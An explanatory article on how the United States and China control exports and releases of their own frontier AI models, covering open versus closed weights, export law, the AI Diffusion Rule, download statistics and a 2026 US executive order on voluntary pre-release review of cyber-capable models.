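# US and Chinese controls on their own frontier AI models

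## How governments can control an AI model

In 2026 the United States and China each began to restrict who may use, receive or own the most capable AI models that their own companies build. That year both governments also joined a statement of Asia-Pacific economies supporting open-source AI. Whether the restrictions and the statement are compatible depends on what a developer hands over when it releases a model and how much of it a government can still control afterwards.

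### What a developer hands over

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful output. For the most advanced systems, known as frontier models, this takes an enormous amount of computing, but running the finished model takes far less. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without asking the developer, and can train it further to change how it behaves.

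Most people use a model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The weights stay on the provider's computers. Governments can control this arrangement most easily, because a known company can refuse a customer, a country or everyone. In June 2026, after a US export order on its Fable and Mythos models, the American developer Anthropic turned both off for all users worldwide. The order concerned foreign persons, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not block foreigners alone at short notice, as the law firm Mayer Brown recounts on Mondaq (2026).

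With an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that users can then run and adapt the model on their own machines, within the terms of its licence. Nobody can recall the copies. A government can make the company take down its download page, punish the company, and control its next model, but none of this affects a user abroad who already has the file.

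With open-source AI, in the strict sense, the developer publishes the weights along with the code and the information about training data that others need to study and rebuild the system. Most of China's leading developers publish weights but usually keep their training data, data-processing pipelines and training code private, according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. An open-weight release therefore makes the model public but leaves much of the method for building it private, and a government can still try to keep that method inside the country. Official statements often say "open-source" when they mean open-weight, so a reader has to check each time which of the two a government has endorsed.

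Developers can also mix these forms. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, observed that companies that publish weights do not always publish those of their most advanced models. The department's *NTIA Solicits Comments on Open-Weight AI Models* says that open weights broaden access and may speed up safety research, but might also make harm from advanced models larger and more likely.

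### Five points of control

The law can treat the same AI model differently depending on how it leaves the country. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026), a Chinese law firm's guide for exporters, says in its full title that sending one AI model abroad in four different ways leads to four different legal conclusions. Between them, the US and Chinese governments have intervened, or proposed to, at five points: the transfer of weights, remote use, the know-how that people carry, the ownership of the company and the timing of a release.

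The most obvious thing for a government to control is the file of weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS presented the control as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a larger rule on advanced chips, but announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deleted the entry for model weights from the export control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

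Controlling remote use means regulating access to a model whose weights never leave the provider's machines. The June 2026 order to Anthropic did this by treating API access as an export that needs a licence. China's commerce ministry has said that the country's draft export rules of October 2026 would require a licence for transfers of weights above set thresholds but would not cover access to certain AI services through APIs, websites and apps. Each government has targeted the main way its own companies' best models reach other countries. The leading American companies mostly sell access and keep their weights, while the leading Chinese ones mostly publish theirs.

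Know-how is harder to control. Engineers remember how their company prepared its data and which training methods failed. A rival with that knowledge and enough chips may be able to build a similar model without access to the original weights. The Anthropic order covered the company's foreign employees inside the United States.

Ownership matters because whoever buys a company gets its weights, code and staff. In December 2025 the American company Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved to Singapore, but China's commerce ministry still reviewed the purchase. A security review under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then led to the deal's reversal, as ChinaTalk describes.

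A government can also ask a company to delay a model's general release. On 26 June 2026 a second American developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. It called this a short-term step. Earlier that month the White House had set up a voluntary scheme for cooperation on new models by executive order. For an open-weight model, controls over the weights can work only before release.

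### US export law

Congress supplied the main authority in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act restored the president's statutory power to control exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, for reasons of national security and foreign policy (Congressional Research Service, 2020). BIS exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and chairs an interagency process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.

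A licence under the EAR is official permission for an export that would otherwise be prohibited. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what, according to a BIS brochure for newcomers. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, software and technology, each with a classification number. Many everyday commercial items are not on the list and fall into a residual class called EAR99, according to an overview in the National Law Review. Exporters usually don't need a licence for these items, though they may need one for a particular customer or use.

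In US law, "export" covers more than shipping goods abroad. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, the section of the EAR that defines the word, includes sending an item out of the country "in any manner", so an upload to a foreign server can qualify. It also includes giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This is called a deemed export, and it counts as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A San Francisco company that shows controlled source code to a Chinese citizen on a work visa, under this rule, has exported the code to China. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from a US national laboratory, lists reading plans, conversation and hands-on training among the ways to release technology, so a release can happen without transferring a file. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the compiled form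 of a program that machines run and people cannot easily read.

AI models fit these categories awkwardly. "Technology" in the EAR means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and it is not obvious what that other item would be for a finished model. The January 2025 rule avoided this problem for model weights by giving them their own entry on the Commerce Control List. That entry is gone, so the list no longer has a classification written for weights.

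eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology and software from the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), with some exceptions, once they are available to the public without restrictions on their further spread. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share appear to meet that description, so US export law applies to companies that keep their weights closed but largely not to those that release them. The January 2025 rule also covered only closed weights.

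The industry had long understood that the EAR did not cover remote use either. BIS had advised that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and adds that BIS had pressed for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend its authority. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026. An order that treats API access to a model as an export therefore has a disputed legal basis.

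Commerce chose an is-informed letter for Anthropic. BIS uses these letters to tell one company that specific exports now need a licence, even if they needed none the day before and appear on no control list. An is-informed letter creates a legal requirement, whereas some of the other warnings BIS sends exporters about foreign customers only call for a closer look at the buyer, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024). BIS can also issue the letters quickly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reports that BIS sent them to chip companies in 2022, ahead of its general rule of 7 October on chip exports to China. The lawyer in that headline complained of unequal treatment. A company with a letter must stop those exports and apply for a licence, while a competitor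 with a similar product and no letter may carry on selling.

### Chinese export law

The State Council's *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import* (2020) allow technology exports unless another rule forbids or limits them. They define export broadly as moving technology out of China by trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, including patent licensing, the assignment of technical secrets and technical services. Since investment counts, a corporate deal can amount to a technology export even if no one sells the technology separately.

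The exceptions are in a published list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) draws up with the Ministry of Science and Technology. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the catalogue has two parts. A short part names prohibited technologies (code J), which may not leave China under any circumstances, and a much longer part names restricted technologies (code X), which need an export licence. For technology in neither part, the exporter only has to register the contract, which is valid with or without registration.

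In recent years MOFCOM has used the catalogue mostly for fields where China dominates world production, such as processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials. The October 2026 draft would add frontier AI models.

Under MOFCOM's *禁止出口限制出口技术管理办法* (2009 measures on prohibited and restricted technology exports), a company that wants to export restricted technology applies to its province's commerce department. The province has 30 working days to decide. Its commerce department considers whether the export suits China's trade and industrial policy and its international commitments. Its science department asks experts to review the technical questions, above all whether the export would endanger national security. If the application succeeds, the company receives a letter of intent valid for three years.

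The company may not hold substantive negotiations with the foreign side or make any legally binding promise until it has that letter. It can then negotiate and sign the contract, which it submits when applying for the licence itself. The province decides within 15 working days, and the contract takes effect only on the day the licence is issued. The applicant must be an entity registered in China, so a foreign company has to apply through a Chinese subsidiary or an export agent, as Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023) points out.

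MOFCOM and the science ministry supervise, and each province files its approvals with MOFCOM once a year. Formally, then, a provincial office would decide whether a restricted frontier model may leave the country. The measures do not specify how free that office would be in a case that Beijing cares about. The original 2001 *Regulations on Technology Import and Export Administration*, available in English from WIPO, provide for fines of one to five times the illegal income and for criminal prosecution in serious cases.

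This procedure is written for exports with a foreign buyer, a contract and a list of documents to hand over. An open-weight release has none of these, because the developer posts a file and strangers download it. MOFCOM seems aware of the gap. The registration form it issued with the October 2026 draft includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

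### What an APEC statement commits a government to

Companies can be punished for breaking export law, but statements by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) are not binding. APEC has 21 members, including the United States and China, and calls them economies because Hong Kong and Taiwan take part in their own right. It describes its decisions as non-binding and its cooperation as voluntary. The US government describes APEC the same way on the US Trade Representative's page *Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation*.

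APEC members decide by consensus, which gives their joint texts some political weight. The Chengdu Statement, the 2026 text in favour of open-source AI, therefore contains only wording that both Washington and Beijing accepted. But APEC has no court and no penalties. A member can praise open-source AI in a joint statement and require a licence for model weights a month later without breaking any APEC rule, and a company that ignored the requirement could not use the statement as a legal defence.

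## Early controls and the spread of open-weight models, 2020 to 2025

### China lists recommendation algorithms

In August 2020, six years before China proposed adding frontier models to its export catalogue, it used the catalogue to gain a say over the sale of TikTok's US business. President Trump had ordered ByteDance, the video app's Chinese owner, to sell the business that month, and American companies were bidding for it. On 28 August MOFCOM and the science ministry published a revised catalogue with 23 additions to the restricted part, by the count of TechCentral, a South African technology news site.

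Five of the additions are about AI. In CSET's translation, *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* (2020), they cover speech synthesis, interactive interfaces such as speech recognition, automatic scoring of spoken language, automatic marking of exam papers, and "personalized recommendation technology based on data analysis". TikTok uses such technology to choose each user's next video. The catalogue named no company, but the state news agency Xinhua quoted Cui Fan, a trade professor, as saying that the interface and recommendation items might involve ByteDance. CSET's translator thought Beijing had let an academic say this so that it could still allow the sale. MOFCOM gave a purely regulatory reason for the change, according to White & Case's *China Expands Export Controls*.

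The listing required ByteDance to get a licence before transferring the recommendation technology to a foreign buyer, and preliminary approval before continuing the negotiations already under way. This in effect gave Beijing a veto over the most valuable part of the deal. ByteDance could still have sold the US business without the algorithm, but the buyer would have had to replace the part of the app widely thought to keep people watching.

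ByteDance did not complete a sale that year. The listing was one reason, but US courts also blocked Trump's ban on the app, and the next administration dropped it.

The entry stayed in the catalogue. It describes technologies by what they do and sets no threshold of size or performance. Its phrase "interactive understanding technology" could perhaps cover chatbots, but the Chinese government did not use it to stop Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their language models.

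### The 10^26 threshold

The US government began with a reporting requirement. *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training very large models or planned to. Until the department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that China's draft export rules of October 2026 reuse. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its safety tests. After reporting, it could still sell the model abroad or publish the weights.

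Regulators liked thresholds based on the number of operations used in training because developers fix a computing budget before training starts, so a company knows in advance whether a rule will apply. More computing also tends to produce a better model when the design stays the same. But the number of operations does not directly measure what a model can do. As methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, and a fixed threshold then misses models as capable as those it was intended to cover.

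US export controls at the time covered advanced chips and the machines that make them. During 2024 BIS studied with other departments and the intelligence agencies whether to control AI models as well. Reuters reported in May 2024 that Commerce was considering limits on exports of closed models and might reuse the 10^26 figure. In July NTIA published a report that favoured monitoring the risks of open-weight models over restricting the models. The plan that came out of this work covered only closed models.

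President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had put the same threshold into an export rule before the revocation.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025, in the last week of Biden's presidency. Its entry for model weights, classification 4E091, covered the "parameters" of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

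BIS gave several reasons for controlling weights. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, say, a chemical weapon. Weights are also easy to copy, so a single theft could give a hostile group permanent use of the model.

The entry explains how to count training operations. For a simple model with N parameters, each piece of training data (in a language model, a short fragment of text called a token) takes about 2N operations to pass forward through the model and 4N to pass back as the weights adjust. Training on D pieces therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a model with one trillion parameters would reach 10^26 after about 17 trillion pieces. Operations used for fine-tuning also counted. If more than a tenth of the training operations used data generated by a single unpublished model, the developer had to add the operations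 spent on training that model. Without this provision, a company could have trained a large model, used it to teach a smaller one and exported the smaller one freely.

Exporting these weights to any country required a licence. BIS would presume approval for 18 partners, among them Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, and presume denial everywhere else. A licence exception let companies based in the United States or a partner country keep weights in most other places if they met security conditions, but not in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The control also covered closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

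BIS placed no new limits on use through APIs, and it exempted foreign employees of companies based in the United States or partner countries from the deemed-export requirement for weights. The 2026 order to Anthropic would restrict both API use and foreign employees' access. BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting people around the world keep using the models.

The rule exempted open-weight models, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, said that it did not inhibit their publication in any way. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It thought that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks "for now", citing small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that build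 translation tools. Users could also train a published model further without bringing it under control, as long as the additional training used no more than 25 percent of the original operations or a fixed allowance, whichever was higher. BIS gave the allowance inconsistently, as 2.5 × 10^25 operations in the entry and 2 × 10^25 in the preceding explanation.

BIS also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model, so the control on closed models depended on progress in open ones. The text did not require the published model to be American. If a Chinese company had released weights as good as those of a controlled American model, the American company could in principle have asked BIS to lift the control on its model.

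### How the rule ended

The weights control was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce said it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected mainly to the burden on American companies. The announcement was a press release, however, so it did not repeal the regulation.

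A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, addressed the question in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce had told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a new rulemaking. GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the blanket policy of not enforcing it was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The November 2026 rule that deleted 4E091 also removed the linked control on foreign-trained models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Until then, including during the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models, the US control list had an entry for frontier weights that the government was not enforcing.

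### DeepSeek R1 and the turn to open weights

On the day Trump revoked the 2023 order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek posted the weights under a licence that let anyone use, change and sell them.

Neither US threshold would have covered R1. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for that training, roughly a thirtieth of 10^26. The further training that turned V3 into R1 would not have added enough to reach 10^26.

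Chinese open-weight models were already strong by then. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates the rise of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, to a release in September 2024. It finds that China's best open model passed America's in December 2024, with V3, on a public site where people compare chatbot answers without knowing which model wrote them. After R1, other Chinese companies followed. Baidu, whose chief executive had long argued that closed models were better, announced in February 2025 that it would open its next Ernie models, and did so at the end of June. Several other Chinese developers released strong open models that summer.

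Chinese companies had practical reasons to release open weights. A foreign business that would not send its data to a server in China can run downloaded weights on its own machines. US chip controls limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve, but when the weights are open, the users or their cloud providers supply the chips. A company with few paying customers abroad also gives up little revenue by publishing its weights, and it may gain reputation and recruits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the advantage from keeping a model closed is temporary, and that openness helps attract talent.

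How much each reason mattered is partly guesswork. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) connects the growth of Chinese open models with US pressure, and the chip shortage makes that plausible. US pressure can't be the whole explanation, because Meta, an American company with plenty of chips, also published the weights of its Llama models. A company that is behind in selling access to AI has a reason to give its models away, whichever country it is based in.

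### Both governments come round to open models

The Chinese government had backed open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan, before chatbots were an issue. In 2025 it began supporting open AI models more directly. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the day R1 came out, and President Xi Jinping included him in a gathering of business leaders in February. In July the government published a plan for global AI governance that supported open-source cooperation, and in August the State Council called for stronger open-source AI communities as part of a campaign to spread AI through the economy. Officials were largely endorsing what the companies had already done. Open models suited the government because they won users abroad and made China look generous with its technology while the United States was restricting chip exports.

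The Trump administration reached a similar position out of concern about that success. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, argued that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. The plan left each developer to decide whether to release weights. It proposed helping start-ups and academics get cheaper access to computing and encouraging small businesses to adopt open models. In August OpenAI released GPT-OSS, its first open-weight language models in several years.

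The Biden administration had tolerated open-weight models because it judged their risks acceptable for the time being. The Trump administration wanted more American ones because it expected the world to build on such models and did not want them to be Chinese. Neither the US nor the Chinese government ruled out restricting the strongest models. In the autumn, both joined an AI initiative of APEC members.

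### Downloads, 2025 to 2026

Hugging Face, an American website, is the main place where developers post open models. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models there and assigned each to the region where its developer is headquartered. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, within days of the Action Plan.

| Developer's region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 |
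|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Qwen alone accounted for 942 million of the downloads by March 2026, about twice as many as Llama. In February 2026, 70 percent of newly posted adaptations of the tracked models were built on Chinese ones, up from 10 percent in November 2023.

Downloads are a poor count of users. Automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once may serve it to millions of people. The figures also leave out other download sites, such as China's ModelScope. Most importantly for a debate about frontier models, about three quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on modest hardware. The larger GPT-OSS model was the most downloaded model of 100 to 250 billion parameters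 by May 2026, with 37.8 million downloads. Chinese developers lead again among the very largest models, where R1 had 24.8 million.

Other measures also show wide use of Chinese open models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of the text processed by leading open models in January 2026. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examined all of Hugging Face rather than a chosen set of language models and reached many of the same conclusions. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among AI research papers that used only one model family and used an open one, 60.5 percent used a Chinese family. OpenAI's GPT-OSS appeared in 0.7 percent of papers.

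Users also turn releases into many new models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* samples 189 official releases by American and Chinese developers and 1,792 versions that other people tuned or derived from official releases, an average of more than nine per release. A government that later regretted a release would also have to deal with every version made from it.

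### Is it futile to control only closed models?

Critics of controls on closed models can argue that a hostile group seeking help to break into computer networks will download an open model if one can do the job. Banning exports of an equally good American model would then affect only the American company's sales. Foreign customers who lose access can also switch to the open model. Since the best open models are now mostly Chinese, the control may help China, the country it was aimed at.

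BIS accepted much of this in the AI Diffusion Rule. It did not control models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It wrote that controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier would be "ineffective". BIS defended the rule only for models better than any available for download, arguing that a staged release would give governments and companies time to learn what each generation could do and to prepare safeguards before the weights spread.

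The reply is sound, but its value depends on how long the lead is and what people do with that time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, using a different method, it put the average lag at about three months. The lead may be longer in the areas that worry governments most. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's best model trailed the leading American ones on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. The centre is part of a government that wants American models to win, so its comparison deserves some caution.

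Even a three-month lead could be useful in cybersecurity if companies use the stronger model in that time to find and repair flaws in their own software. For slower work, such as changing how laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, three months is probably too short. Washington can't lengthen the lead by restricting American models alone, because only Beijing can require Chinese companies to withhold theirs.

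The argument about lost customers is weaker against the AI Diffusion Rule than against a ban on remote use. Under the rule, a bank in Brazil could have kept using the best American model through an API and would have had little reason to switch to a Chinese one. If Washington also cut off the API, the bank would have to use the best model still available to it, which by 2026 might well be a Chinese model it could download for free.

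## The US executive order on reviewing frontier models, June 2026

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The Trump administration's 2025 plan left each AI developer to decide what to release. Officials began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model it would not offer to the general public.

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another flaw was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five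 million times without detecting it. Mythos also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Defenders can use the same ability to repair their software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use. The company said it would make models of this strength widely available only after developing safeguards to block their most dangerous uses.

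Anthropic had chosen this restriction itself, but in late April the White House told the company that it opposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, yet OpenAI could widen access to it without the same scrutiny.

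Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing on 2 June, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries after several weeks of work with its partners and the US government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. In October it moved the project's members into a larger programme for vetted security professionals.

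### The cancelled draft

Officials disagreed about how far the government should go. According to a New York Times report of 4 May, quoted in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026), the White House feared political blame if someone used AI for a devastating cyberattack. The administration also wanted to know whether new models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Some officials favoured a system that would give the government first access to a model but no power to block its release.

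Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, described a much stricter policy, under which new models that might create vulnerabilities would be released only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a medicine before a company can sell it. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded publicly that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

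Several agencies also wanted to run the reviews. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, but its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information. The intelligence agencies wanted the job too, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading much of the response to Mythos.

The draft that came out of these negotiations was voluntary. Developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other selected organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic were in favour. Others in the industry wanted to cut the period to 14 days, according to the Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026).

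President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review would slow them down in the race with China, and that a voluntary system might one day become mandatory. Cai and colleagues report that White House officials had thought Sacks supported the text. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

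Other accounts attribute the decision partly to Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta denied this and said the conversations with Trump took place after he had decided. Politico's sources also blamed poor attendance, since several chief executives could not come at short notice.

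Sacks accepted that Mythos was a legitimate concern, but said on his podcast that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. That was a fair description of the leading companies in May 2026, but the next company to build such a model might not withhold it.

Many of Trump's supporters wanted more control. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter asking Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, which is a reason for some caution about its poll.

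### From the draft to the signed order

WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, revived the order within two weeks. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that their models kept getting stronger and that the administration could not put off an order forever. Trump approved the revised text on the evening of 1 June, after a meeting that Sacks joined by phone, and signed it in private the next day.

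The signed order is very close to the leaked draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full. The main change cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The order also names the Secretary of Commerce among the officials to be consulted, while the draft named only the head of NIST, the standards institute within that department.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks kept the framework voluntary, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing. Both features were already in the May draft, so they did not result from the cancellation. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, works at the lobbying firm BGR. In its *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he says that Sacks won a delay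 but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

### How the review works

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives three bodies 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

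The agencies first develop a classified set of tests, or benchmark, for the cyber abilities of AI models. Unlike the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, the benchmark measures the ability that worries the government. But a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will cross the new threshold, because the tests are secret. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

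A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, so read strictly it might refer only to setting the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* takes it to mean that the director also decides whether a particular model is above the threshold, as do most other commentators.

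Under the voluntary framework, the developer can ask the government whether a model in development is likely to be covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. And it can work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

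The 30 days in the order run until the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although WIRED and several other outlets described them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days. It also does not say what should happen if the tests show that a model is dangerous. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, had reported before the planned May signing that the draft would postpone that question.

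The order has no separate provision for open-weight models, so an American company planning to publish a model's weights could submit the model first, like any other developer. Foreign developers have less reason to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that giving a model to an American intelligence agency may raise security concerns in the developer's own country.

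Much of the rest of the order concerns the government's own defences. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) works out the calendar dates.

| Due date | Responsible body | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2026 | Committee on National Security Systems; Pentagon | Prioritise the cyber defence of national security and military systems |
| 2 July 2026 | CISA | Issue binding directives for civilian federal systems; help local governments, hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate |
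| 2 July 2026 | Treasury | Form a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute repairs |
| 2 July 2026 | Office of Management and Budget | Determine whether federal grants can support AI tools that detect flaws |
| 1 August 2026 | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Develop the classified benchmark, the threshold and the voluntary framework |
| 1 August 2026 | Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists |
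| None | Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

The order provides no new money for this work. The Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget.

### The clause against licensing

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing AI models. An agency therefore cannot use the review framework as its legal basis for requiring developers to get approval, as Hassett had suggested.

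Sacks said in a post, quoted in *Sacks Sets Record Straight* on the conservative site NewsBusters, that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime. The clause says only that this section does not give agencies a licensing power. They can still use powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore still require export licences under the 2018 act, and ten days later it did so for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models.

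The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that felt forced into the review could not sue under section 3(c) alone. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and any president can amend or revoke the order.

### Too weak, or compulsory in practice?

Senator Bernie Sanders welcomed Trump's acknowledgement that AI poses a real threat, but said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" and called on Congress to act. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the companies "cannot be trusted to do the right thing voluntarily". California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* includes both statements.

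The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Developers declining is probably the most serious of these gaps, because the companies most willing to submit their models are likely to be those already testing them carefully. A reckless developer can skip the review, and the order sets no penalty for doing so.

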